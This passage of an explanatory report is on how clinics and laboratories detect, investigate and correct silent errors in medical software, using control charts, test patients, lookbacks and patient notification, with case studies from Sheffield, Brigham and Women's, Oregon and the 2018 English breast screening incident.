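| 1 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.25% |

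One empty week means little. Two are suspicious, and after three the clinic should assume that something is wrong until somebody has checked.

Whether to investigate after two empty weeks or three depends on how much trouble false alarms cause. The clinic runs the 1.8% risk again every week, so a two-week rule would go off in a working system about once every 62 weeks. Waiting for a third empty week cuts that to about once in nine years, but it lets errors continue for another week, which means about two more missed patients. For one clinic, catching errors a week sooner is obviously worth an unnecessary phone call every 14 months. A hospital that watched 200 such counts would get about three false alarms a week under the two-week rule and about one every two weeks under the three-week rule.

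The expected number of high-risk results must be proportional to the number of tests. If the clinic sees half as many patients in a holiday week, it should expect one high-risk result instead of the usual two.

### Control charts

A rule about zeros catches only a total failure. A control chart can catch a partial one. It plots a count over time, with a line at the expected number and limits that chance alone would rarely cross. For counts like these, the usual limits are three standard deviations from the line, and the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number:

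limits = expected number ± 3 × √(expected number)

This doesn't work for the small clinic's weekly figures. The lower limit would be 2 − 4.2, which is below zero, so no week could be low enough to cross it. The clinic would have to add up five weeks at a time or use the rule about zeros.

A laboratory that expects 10 high-risk results a week has control limits of about 0.5 and 19.5. If a fault cut its count to four a week, roughly what happened in Sheffield, the count would still be inside the limits. Control charts therefore have extra rules for smaller changes that persist, such as two points out of three more than two standard deviations from the expected count on the same side, or eight points in a row on the same side. At this laboratory, a fall would trigger an alarm after two weeks out of three with no more than three high-risk results, or eight weeks in a row below 10. One of these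 rules would typically trigger an alarm within about six weeks of the fault starting. The Sheffield laboratory took 20 weeks to notice its fault. In a working system, the rules for a fall would produce a false alarm about once in 15 years, though a hospital with 200 such charts would still get about one a month.

### Norfolk and Norwich, July 2009 to October 2010

The Norfolk and Norwich hospital's mistake in its Down's screening produced too many high-risk results rather than too few. An undated Great Yarmouth Mercury article says the mistake was made in "July last year" and affected tests from July 2009 to October 15, so the outside reviewers must have found it in October 2010.

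Of the 2,247 tests, 176 had put the woman in the wrong risk group. Twelve women at high risk had been told their risk was low, and 164 at low risk had been told it was high. Of those 164 women, 119 then had a diagnostic test such as amniocentesis. At the newspaper's figure of a 1 in 100 risk of miscarriage, that many procedures would cause about one miscarriage on average. The article says no woman ended a pregnancy because of the wrong information, but it doesn't mention miscarriages.

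The laboratory could probably have found this mistake much sooner by counting its high-risk results each month. The fault added a net 152 of them. If about 5% of tests should have been high-risk, the laboratory should have seen about seven a month but saw about 17. The upper limit on a monthly control chart would have been about 15, so the count would most likely have exceeded it within two months. If the normal rate was lower than 5%, the excess would have been even more noticeable.

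At least two outside audits should have finished before October 2010 under the six-monthly schedule in *Down’s syndrome screening quality assurance support service*. The newspaper doesn't explain why they didn't expose the fault.

### Charting the measurements themselves

After a different incident, the English screening authorities urged laboratories not to wait for the six-monthly feedback. PHE Screening's *Improving quality in Down’s, Edwards’ and Patau’s screening laboratories* (2018) recommends charting every woman's blood markers instead of only the final high-risk results. Laboratories express each marker as a multiple of the median, so 1 is typical for a woman at that stage of pregnancy and 2 is twice that level. If the measurements and calculations are correct, the median over many women should stay close to 1.

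The recommended chart is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The software calculates how far each result lies above or below its target on a logarithmic scale and adds the difference to a running total. When the results scatter evenly around the target, the positive and negative differences roughly cancel, so the total moves up and down without a steady trend. When every result is slightly too high, the total climbs steadily, and the slope shows the size of the bias.

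In one example, a marker was reading about 40% too high. After 48 samples the estimated median was 1.45, with a margin of error from 1.21 to 1.72, enough to justify holding the results back and investigating. Only two or three of those 48 women would normally have high-risk results, too few to reveal a problem. The chart is much more sensitive because it includes every woman's result, whether or not it is high-risk. A smaller bias of about 10% could still have been chance after 48 samples but was clear after 200.

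It would not have helped in Sheffield, where the error was in the age rather than the markers. A chart of the ages used in the calculation probably would have. A clinic should chart every important input, including those that seem too simple to go wrong.

The current American standard, *Prenatal screening for trisomy 21 (Down syndrome) using first- and second-trimester biochemistry* (Palomaki, Smith and colleagues, 2025), is voluntary and calls for both kinds of chart. Laboratories should compute each marker's median weekly or monthly and recalculate their reference values after a shift of more than 10%, or a consistent shift of more than 5%. They should also compare their share of positive results with published rates for the same markers and cut-off.

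### Brigham and Women's Hospital: alerts that stopped

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can disturb the thyroid gland. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the record system suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still checked for 40.

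*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how Adam Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the system for a comparison of record systems and chose this alert as his example, but it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff fixed the alert the next day, more than three years after the code had changed.

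The number of alerts did not drop at first, so nobody noticed a change. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the count fell slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. From the trend before and after the fault, the researchers estimated that the alert should have appeared 33,293 times but had appeared 23,519 times, or 29% fewer. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear many times for one patient.

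A control chart can miss a slow decline if the software keeps recalculating the expected number from recent months, because the expected number then falls with the actual number. The software should instead calculate the expected number from a period in which somebody has checked that the rule worked.

The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and investigated three more faults.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | How people found it |
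|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | A drug code changed | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody edited the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | On a graph, after it was over |
| Many reminders at once | A software upgrade | A few days | Many users complained |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside drug database failed after a restart | 19 days | Users complained |

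The lead alert is the most worrying of the four, since Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Somebody had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status but left them blank, so no child could meet them. The researchers estimated that the system failed to show about 208 alerts a day. Any chart of daily alert counts would have shown the drop within days. Someone later removed the conditions, but nobody had recorded either change, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

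The upgrade, by contrast, made the system recommend mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy, and doctors reported errors like this immediately.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 American physicians who oversee hospital information systems. All but two had experienced such faults. Twenty-four said that users had reported them, while only six had found any by reviewing data on how the alerts were performing. The respondents volunteered, so the survey can't show how common the faults are. Wright and colleagues later collected 68 faulty alerts from 14 organizations, and user reports were again the main way people had discovered them. Lists of known faults are therefore likely to underrepresent silent faults relative to noisy ones.

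### Oregon: 226 alert rules over five years

Brigham and Women's had written its own record system. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes the same exercise at an Oregon hospital that used Epic. One researcher looked at five years of graphs for 226 alert rules and picked out 21 that seemed odd. The team then searched the logs and questioned the people who maintained the rules. Four of the 21 were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not classify the other nine.

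Nobody at the hospital had noticed any of the four:

- An alert steered doctors to the right order form for enoxaparin, a blood thinner. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list, and routine maintenance replaced the dummy with the real drug.
- A reminder to give the flu vaccine before discharge stayed off for two winters. The analyst who normally switched it on each year was on leave both times.
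- An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, applied to a clinic whose entry in the scheduling system somebody had retired.
- An alert about missing heart drugs at least doubled after an edit that should have made it rarer. The team never found out why.

At a rate of four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (one rule active for one month), a hospital with 200 rules would have about one malfunction a year. If all nine unclassified cases were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four.

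The nine stayed unclassified mainly because some of the changes were up to five years old and the software had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. A hospital that keeps every version of a rule and investigates an odd graph in the month it appears should be able to classify most such cases.

Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether control charts could replace the expert. Charts were usable for 154 of the rules and flagged 62. These included 18 of the 19 rules in that group that the expert had picked, but also 44 that the expert had passed over, so 29% of the flags agreed with one expert's judgment. Only three of the 62 flagged rules were confirmed malfunctions, about one in 20, but the true number could be higher because nobody investigated the 44 that the expert had passed over. The paper credits the discovery of the missing flu reminder to the expert alone. A seasonal alert is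 supposed to fall to zero every spring, so it needs a comparison with the same month in earlier years.

Investigating all 62 flags at half a day each would take an analyst 31 working days, or about six days for each year of data. That is manageable for one hospital. But an analyst who finds nothing wrong 19 times out of 20 may start closing flags without investigating them, so it makes sense to begin with the rules whose failure could do the most harm.

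### Who notices first

Chozos gives more detail about the Florida hospital whose printed reports left out positive tests for sexually transmitted infections. The laboratory changed its equipment at the end of January 2003, and the program that printed the reports read positives from a field that the new equipment left empty. The emergency department nurse who received the reports was on vacation during the change. Some time after she returned, she grew concerned that the reports showed no positives and went to the laboratory, where technicians found the fault. It had lasted about four months and hidden 275 positive results, 125 of them for patients who had not already received antibiotics as a precaution.

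Two years later, somebody at the laboratory mistakenly switched off a setting that marked results as positive. The same nurse was used to seeing two or three positives a week, so after about two weeks without one she went straight to the laboratory, and staff treated the patients before the delay did any harm. (Chozos gives the delay as two weeks in one place and as no more than a week in another.) At an average of 2.5 positives a week, a working system would have less than a 1% chance of producing none in two weeks.

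Knowing the expected number clearly helped, but the nurse also remembered the earlier failure, and this time she wasn't away when the fault began. The figures are also hard to reconcile, and Chozos does not explain the discrepancy. If the laboratory missed 275 positives in four months, it should have been reporting about 16 a week, and even three days without one would have been alarming.

Chozos compared the Florida case with three others in Britain.

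| Incident | Who noticed first | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, Down's screening | A nurse at another hospital | Too few high-risk results |
| Florida, infection tests | The emergency department nurse | No positive results |
| London, breast screening | Another screening service | Old images that did not fit the letter a woman had received |
| Greater Manchester, breast imaging | A radiologist's colleagues | Unusually short, brusque reports |

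In both cases that involved software, a nurse outside the laboratory was the first to notice a problem, when expected positive results did not arrive. People in that position know what is normal for their patients but can't inspect the system, so they can only report a suspicion. Laboratory staff, who can inspect it, seldom learn what happened to the patients. In Manchester, where no software was at fault, managers responded to the first complaint by checking the radiologist's references, which were good. They treated the errors that colleagues found later as isolated, and suspended him only after colleagues found many mistakes in a single list of patients.

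Chozos suggests giving clinics software that graphs their own results, so that a nurse can give a date and a number when calling. He also suggests a dedicated phone line whose staff log every call. Nobody had tested these ideas when he proposed them. His four cases are all failures that did a lot of damage. Faults that a laboratory catches on the first day rarely get an inquiry, so laboratories may be better at noticing faults than the table suggests.

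*Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals. Staff said that front-line clinicians found most of the errors the record system caused. One pharmacist on the informatics team said that nothing in the system alerted the team to them. But the paper also cites an earlier study of two hospitals in which staff had detected only 13% of the 493 such errors that researchers found, so clinicians may miss most errors even if they find most of those that are detected.

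### What counts cannot reveal

Counting positive results won't reveal that a laboratory swapped two patients' tubes, because the total stays the same. Counting also doesn't work for very rare results, such as the inversion that Invitae's test missed for 11 months. Finding these errors requires a case with a known answer or a second source of information about the same patient.

Palomaki and colleagues want at least two positive controls in every batch, one with a typical level of the marker and one near the level at which a doctor would act. The second matters more for detecting silent errors, because a small bias can move a borderline result across the cut-off while leaving a typical one on the correct side.

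**Test patients** are invented records used to check the software. Palomaki and colleagues tell laboratories to verify their risk software after every update. Wright and colleagues recommend having someone other than a rule's author test old rules as well as new ones in the live system. For example, whoever edited the lead alert probably meant to change a different rule, and would have tested only that one.

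A good set of test patients includes one who is clearly abnormal, one who is normal, and one just above and one just below every important threshold. As the QRISK2 fault showed, staff should enter each case the way a doctor would. They should also create new records regularly, because old ones can miss a fault. At Brigham and Women's, a test patient recorded as taking amiodarone since before November 2009 would have carried the drug's old code, so the alert would have kept appearing for that patient throughout the three years in which it failed for new patients.

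Comparing a new result with the patient's earlier ones, which laboratories call a delta check, can reveal an error. Suppose a man's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has been about 0.9 mg/dL for years and today is 3.1. Either his kidneys are failing or the blood is someone else's, and both possibilities warrant a phone call. The same check works for risk scores. If a smoker's ten-year risk of a heart attack drops from 22% to 12% in a year, and neither the smoking nor the treatment has changed, the calculation probably no longer includes one of the patient's diagnoses. The check is useless for a first test, and it can't expose a fault that was already present when the earlier results were produced.

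In external quality assessment, an outside body sends a laboratory samples to test. This can catch mistakes that the laboratory has built into its own controls, such as a wrong reference value. The samples have to go through the same steps as patients' samples, or they test only how well the laboratory does when it takes extra care. For Down's screening, Palomaki and colleagues want the scheme to check the calculated ages and risks as well as the chemistry. A scheme that checked only the chemistry would have missed the Sheffield laboratory's error.

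### When an AI model drifts

An AI model can get worse without anyone changing it. This is called drift, and it happens when the data the model receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a new kind of patient may start arriving, staff may record information differently, or doctors may begin ordering a test earlier.

Charts of a model's inputs and scores can show that something has changed. If the share of patients with no recorded oxygen level doubles, or the typical score gradually rises, someone should find out why. But a model can get worse while these charts stay steady. Suppose a model flags 100 chest X-rays a month, and 30 of those patients turn out to have the disease. After a change of scanner, it still flags 100, but only 15 have the disease. Because the number of alerts is the same, staff can detect the problem only by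 checking later diagnoses.

Running the same few hundred stored cases through the model every month also helps. If the answers change, somebody has altered the software, perhaps through an unannounced update from the seller. If the answers stay the same while accuracy on current patients falls, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients or the data, such as images coming from a new scanner.

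### Outcomes that arrive late

Later diagnoses are the best evidence of whether a system's results were correct, but also the slowest to arrive. Doctors usually know within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a cancer missed on a scan may go undiagnosed for years. Nobody can fully check a ten-year heart risk calculated in 2026 until 2036.

Counting false alerts too early makes the total too high. If it takes up to three months to confirm a cancer after an alert, most of last month's alerts will look false today. Reviewers should give every month's alerts the same three months before judging them, so the newest reliable figure will always be three months old.

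Hospitals also tend to follow up only positive results. Palomaki and colleagues ask laboratories to collect outcomes for women with positive screening results whenever possible, and to follow all pregnancies if they have the resources. Laboratories need to follow all pregnancies to learn how many affected ones the test missed, because outcomes after positive results show only how many of those results were right.

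When waiting isn't possible, specialists can reread a random sample of the results the model called normal. The sample has to be large, because if one in every 200 of those results is a missed case, a sample of 600 would still contain no missed cases about 5% of the time.

### When treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 would become critically ill without early treatment. It flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the critical illness among them.

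| | If nobody acted on the alerts | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who become critically ill | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who become critically ill | 10 | 10 |
| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| Critically ill patients the model had flagged | 80% | 67% |

The same model looks worse in the second column because 20 of its correct warnings led to successful treatment and now count as false alarms. More effective treatment would make it look even worse. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the new version may learn that patients with the same warning signs usually do well, and stop flagging them.

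The bias can also go in the opposite direction. With sepsis, for example, an alert can prompt the tests and treatment that later count as evidence of disease. Which effect is larger depends on the condition and on how the hospital defines a case, so a change in measured accuracy after launch is hard to interpret on its own.

Recording what staff did after each alert, and when, makes the figures easier to interpret. Reviewers can then use the notes from a sample of apparent false alarms to judge whether the patient was already getting worse before treatment began. A comparison group provides stronger evidence. Penda Health kept one by running its tool without showing the output to some clinicians. This is no longer possible once everyone is using the model, so a hospital should collect and save the comparison data during the rollout.

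## Correcting wrong results and telling those affected

When a count, a test patient or a nurse's concern leads staff to suspect that a system is producing wrong results, the clinic has to act before it knows the cause. Staff check the concern, stop or bypass the system, save the evidence, find the cause and work out which patients may have been affected. Then they recalculate the results, contact patients, correct every copy of the wrong ones and test the repair. Some steps should begin on suspicion alone, while others do harm if they come too early.

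### The first day

In Sheffield, the officer who took the nurse's first call asked a colleague whether the program was fine and wrote nothing down. A proper check might have taken an hour. Whoever takes such a call should record the date, the caller and what looked odd, compare the count with the usual figure, and run data from a few test patients with known answers through the program. If an answer is wrong, or nobody can explain the count by the end of the day, they should pass the concern to someone who can stop the system.

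The clinic has to choose that person in advance. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical technology, wants health systems to decide who has the authority before they introduce an AI tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between overriding the tool on the spot, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to restart. A night nurse should be able to override the tool, but the decision to restart it should wait for someone who has seen evidence that the repair works.

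Stopping a system can also hurt people. If a hospital switches off its sepsis alerts, some patients will get antibiotics later. A workaround is often better. Typing the inputs in by hand, for example, gave correct scores throughout the QRISK2 fault. A laboratory can send samples elsewhere, and a clinic can go back to the previous version if an update caused the fault. When there is no workaround, the choice is between doubtful results and none. In Sheffield, about eight more women got a wrong result each week, so it would have been well worth holding results back for a day or two in January.

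### Records that have to exist already

Staff should copy the system's logs, settings and some of the wrong results before anyone repairs it, because a repair can overwrite them. But nobody can create most of the necessary records afterward.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings, with the date of every change | When the fault began and ended |
| Inputs as the software received them, including blanks and default values | What the result should have been |
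| The original output | Whether the result was wrong, and by how much |
| Who saw the result and what they did | Who may have come to harm |
| Every system and organization that received a copy | Where the wrong result still is |

For text from a language model, the clinic also needs the instructions and documents the model received. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, which would have covered only a small part of the seven years of doubtful QRISK2 scores.

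To find the cause, the team tries to reproduce a wrong result from its saved inputs. If the old version of the software gives the right answer and the new version gives the wrong one for the same record, that is strong evidence that the update caused the error. An error that merely began around the time of an update could have another cause.

Once the team knows the cause, it can define the exposed group as everyone whose data went through the step while it was faulty. That includes people who got no result and people who have since moved away. The group can be far larger than the number of people harmed. Invitae had to re-examine about 50,000 samples to find eight false negatives.

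### A lookback on 20,000 risk scores

A lookback is a search through past results to find every patient whom an error may have affected. In an invented example, a group of clinics uses a program that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and doctors offer a statin to patients whose risk is 10% or higher. The laboratory changes its code for cholesterol. The program can't find the new values, so it fills in an average value without a warning. It scores 20,000 people before a doctor notices. Its estimates are too low for people with high cholesterol and too high for people with low cholesterol.

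The team recalculates every score with the correct cholesterol value and the other inputs from the original date. Using today's inputs would mix the effect of the fault with the effect of aging, a problem that also complicated the QRISK2 recall. Before the team contacts anyone, someone calculates a few dozen of the new scores by hand to check them.

| Group | People | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
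| Scored during the fault | 20,000 | Recalculates |
| Score changed | 5,400 | Corrects the record |
| Rose to 10% or more | 450 | Offers a statin to the 310 who don't take one |
| Fell below 10% | 330 | Reviews the 150 who started a statin because of the score |
| Needs contact first | 40 | Phones within two working days |

Most scores stayed the same because the program could still read an older cholesterol result or because the average happened to be close to the true value. Of the 5,400 that did change, 780 crossed the treatment threshold.

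The 40 people who need contact first include 28 of the 310 untreated people. These 28 have since told a doctor about chest pain, which a falsely low score may have made seem less worrying. The other 12 never crossed the threshold, but their cholesterol is high enough to suggest an inherited disorder, which needs treatment whatever the score. Searching only for threshold crossings would have missed these 12, and the size of the score change alone does not determine who needs contact first.

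How long the others can wait depends on what the delay costs. Suppose the 310 untreated people have an average risk of 12% over ten years, and a statin would prevent a quarter of their heart attacks and strokes:

310 × 0.12 × 0.25 = 9.3 prevented in ten years

That is less than 0.1 a month, so the clinic can take two weeks to check the list, except for the people with chest pain, who can't wait that long.

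A clinic that announced "20,000 patients affected" would be mistaking the number of scores it had to recalculate for the number of patients affected. The British government made a similar mistake on a much larger scale.

### The English breast screening announcement of 2018

On May 2, 2018, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not been invited to their final breast screening since 2009. He blamed a "computer algorithm failure", according to UK Parliament's *Statement* (2018). He said between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened. He warned that this estimate came from a statistical model and that doctors disagreed on whether screening helped women of that age, according to the transcript at Streetguide's *PARLIAMENTARY DEBATE*.

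The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which Hunt had ordered, found that the main problem was one sentence in a document from November 2013. It found no systemic IT error. The systems were dated and unwieldy but had broadly worked as intended.

Screening units invite women every three years, in batches based on year of birth. A woman's last invitation therefore comes in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70. The 2013 document said that units should keep inviting women within 36 months of their last screening "until they reach the age of 71". Under that wording, a woman whose last invitation came at 67 was due another at 70. Apparently nobody meant to change the policy, and nobody told the units or altered the software. In 2018, officials at Public Health England, the agency in charge of the investigation, compared the records with that sentence, and a great many women screened on the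 usual schedule appeared to have missed an invitation.

| Number of women | What it counted |
|---|---|
| 450,000 | The highest possible number, including women who had died or moved |
| 195,565 | Women the agency had contacted by May 18 |
| About 122,000 | Women offered an extra screening after further checks |
| About 5,000 | Women whom units should have invited under the usual policy but had not |

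The 5,000 missed invitations were real. Some came from staff errors in two complicated systems, and some from units that fell behind schedule. Software played a small part, through a mismatch between the units' methods and an algorithm for AgeX, a trial of screening at younger and older ages. If a unit dated a batch January 2016 when the screening had begun in December 2015, the software could put a woman who was still 69 into the trial's over-70 group, half of whom got no invitation.

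The estimate of shortened lives depended on the count. Hawkes, in *Breast cancer screening error*, gives a rough check by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, based on the program's claim that it prevents one early death per 1,400 screenings, and on 70% of invited women attending:

450,000 / 1,400 × 0.7 = 225

The same formula gives 61 for 122,000 women and two or three for 5,000. The first figure is consistent with the "fewer than 75" that Hunt gave in June, according to Digital Health's *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures*. Even these figures depend on one more screening at 70 doing as much good as an earlier one, and a Cambridge epidemiologist told Hawkes there was no evidence either way. Up to 800 women may also have avoided unnecessary biopsies and operations because they were not screened.

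The Independent Breast Screening Review faults the officials for acting too slowly as well as too hastily. They declared an incident in January, told ministers in mid-March and first met the other responsible organizations in April. NHS Digital, which held the data, joined those meetings less than three weeks before the announcement. The AgeX team had told the agency that the algorithm was working as designed, and the agency's own quality lead for breast screening had explained that units had always used the year of birth. Officials relied instead on advice about the 2013 document from lawyers who did not have all the facts.

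Spending more time on the same approach would probably have produced the same mistake. A quicker check would have been to pick 20 women from the list and ask their screening units why each had received no further invitation. Most units would have answered that the woman had already had her final invitation.

A clinic can act on a suspected error before it has a full explanation. It can stop the system on suspicion and phone the few patients in danger as soon as the error looks likely. In a public statement at that stage, it can give a range for the number affected and say that the cause is unknown. Hunt was careful in what he said about the deaths, but he named a cause that nobody had established and used the largest available count.

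### Telling patients

The screening units learned of the incident on the day of the announcement. They then received the lists of women in their areas over at least two weeks, so staff had no answers for many callers. Hawkes reported more than 8,000 calls to the national helpline on its first day, and the review found that the helpline's advice was not always correct. The clinic in the invented case should brief its own staff and the patients' regular doctors first, and book appointments before it sends letters.

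Each message should start with the patient's own result and what they need to do, for example, "Your risk score in March was 8%. It should have been 12%. Please come in to discuss treatment. You do not need to do anything before then." A general account of the software fault can come later in the message. Staff should phone the 40 urgent patients and keep trying if there is no answer. They should check for deaths and changes of address before writing to the rest.

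It is harder to decide what to tell the 4,620 people whose score changed without crossing the threshold. They have a right to an accurate record, but an alarming letter could do more harm than a score change from 4% to 5%. A correction in the online record and a note for the next appointment are probably enough.

In a survey of the women contacted, many said the extra letters in 2018 had made them feel anxious, let down or angry, though a fifth of those who replied had not been concerned. Some who had breast cancer wondered whether an earlier screening would have spared them harsh treatment. Only 2,496 of about 122,000 women answered, so the proportions are uncertain.

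The law sets some minimum duties. American laboratories that discover an error in a reported result must promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both versions. In England, a duty of candour requires health care organizations to tell patients about safety incidents above a certain level of harm and to apologize.

### Correcting every copy and testing the repair

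Before anyone finds a wrong result, it may spread through referrals and summaries, as the mistaken aspirin allergy did, and reach registries and patients' online records. Sending a corrected report only to the original doctor leaves those copies unchanged. The map of the result's path shows where to find them, and someone should open each one to confirm that the correction arrived. The old result should remain visible but clearly marked as wrong, since deleting it would hide the reason for past decisions. Relatives who acted on a wrong genetic result also need the correction.

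Staff should test the repair by rerunning the cases that came out wrong, some that came out right, and the usual set of test patients. They should check old records separately, because a repair may affect only new ones, as happened with the VA's drug data. After the restart, the clinic should watch the relevant counts more closely for a few weeks.

### Where errors are reported

After a clinic fixes a fault in its system, hundreds of other clinics may still have the same fault. The clinic should report it to the system's maker, which can warn the others, and to an outside body in case the maker doesn't.

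In the United States, the main public record of medical device problems is the FDA's MAUDE database. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, generally within 30 days. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, and most concerned just two, a system that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor. Those two products were not necessarily the worst, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting and the database doesn't show how often people used each device.

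None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Two were classified as deaths, but neither described a death caused by the device. The form doesn't work for a model that has gradually become less accurate for one group of patients, because there may be no single event to report.

Searching by problem type doesn't solve this. openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 156,996 reports of incorrect or imprecise results for about four months of 2026, but these cover every kind of device. The coding scheme in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* puts AI in the same category as all other software.

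Reports can also be late. A study in *The BMJ* examined 6,308 summary reports, each covering several events, for all types of device. According to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), 55% missed the deadline, and errors on the forms led to an undercount of 11,902 events. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that the researchers criticized the FDA for allowing this.

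The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a system called AEMS in May 2026, and UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* described the change as still under way in October. AEMS makes reports public sooner, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that a report still doesn't prove that a product caused the event.

Device rules do not cover many errors. General chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, as ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) points out, although clinicians use them. National incident systems are broader. In England, staff can record any safety incident in Learn from Patient Safety Events and report faulty devices, including software, to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. But such systems depend on someone noticing an error and choosing to report it. About half of patient safety events in the United States go unreported,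 according to government figures in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) attributes this to a culture in which staff fear being blamed.

In August 2026 ECRI extended its reporting network, which dates from 1972, to AI errors. Anyone in health care can report an error for free and in confidence, even one that staff caught before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of hazards. By November it had begun receiving reports of AI errors, and it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use.

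ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety or quality. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision. The sample is too small and selective to give a national rate, but the 35% is concerning because people are unlikely to report an error they aren't sure they saw.

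### Who may be liable

The invented cholesterol fault could lead to claims against four parties. The software maker designed a program that replaced a missing value without a warning. The laboratory changed a code and may not have told anyone. The clinics did not test the program after the change. A doctor may have relied on a low score despite knowing that the patient's cholesterol was very high.

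*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes how American law might treat three of these parties, though precedents are scarce. A maker can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn of known limits. A hospital can be liable for choosing an unsuitable system, failing to monitor it or leaving it on when it performs badly. A clinician is still expected to meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software. According to a survey the paper cites, the public doesn't necessarily see rejecting the software's advice as safer for the doctor.

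A maker's contract may disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the maker's losses, so a hospital should read those clauses before it buys. Federal law also protects makers of devices with premarket approval from many lawsuits under state law, but it generally doesn't protect makers of devices with 510(k) clearance, which include nearly all AI devices.

New European Union product liability rules cover products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. They count software, including AI, as a product, so a patient injured by defective software can claim against its maker without proving negligence. A court can also presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose.

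Laboratories already face ordinary negligence claims. David and Minette Judice Guidry sued GeneDx in a Louisiana state court in April 2026 on behalf of their child. They allege that the company's negligent genetic testing led to the child being wrongly diagnosed with epilepsy, and that the child took medication for it and suffered substantial injury before the diagnosis was corrected. No court has ruled on these claims, and GeneDx's request to move the case to federal court concerns only jurisdiction. Legal Newsline's account does not establish that software was involved.

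The claims in the lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system and the Kaiser cancer diagnosis are also unproven. In Isis Spencer's case, which did not involve AI, the jury held the second hospital partly responsible even though the contamination happened at the first. A hospital that acts on another organization's wrong automated result could face the same argument.

Patients usually have to prove both that the error occurred and that it changed what happened to them. After the 2018 announcement, a law firm told Hawkes that damages could run into millions of pounds, but a woman would first have had to show that she regularly attended screening. She would probably also have needed evidence that the missed screening could have found her cancer early enough to matter. In the cholesterol case, a patient who had a heart attack would need the original score, the corrected score and some evidence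 that they would have accepted a statin. The clinic would need the same records to defend itself.
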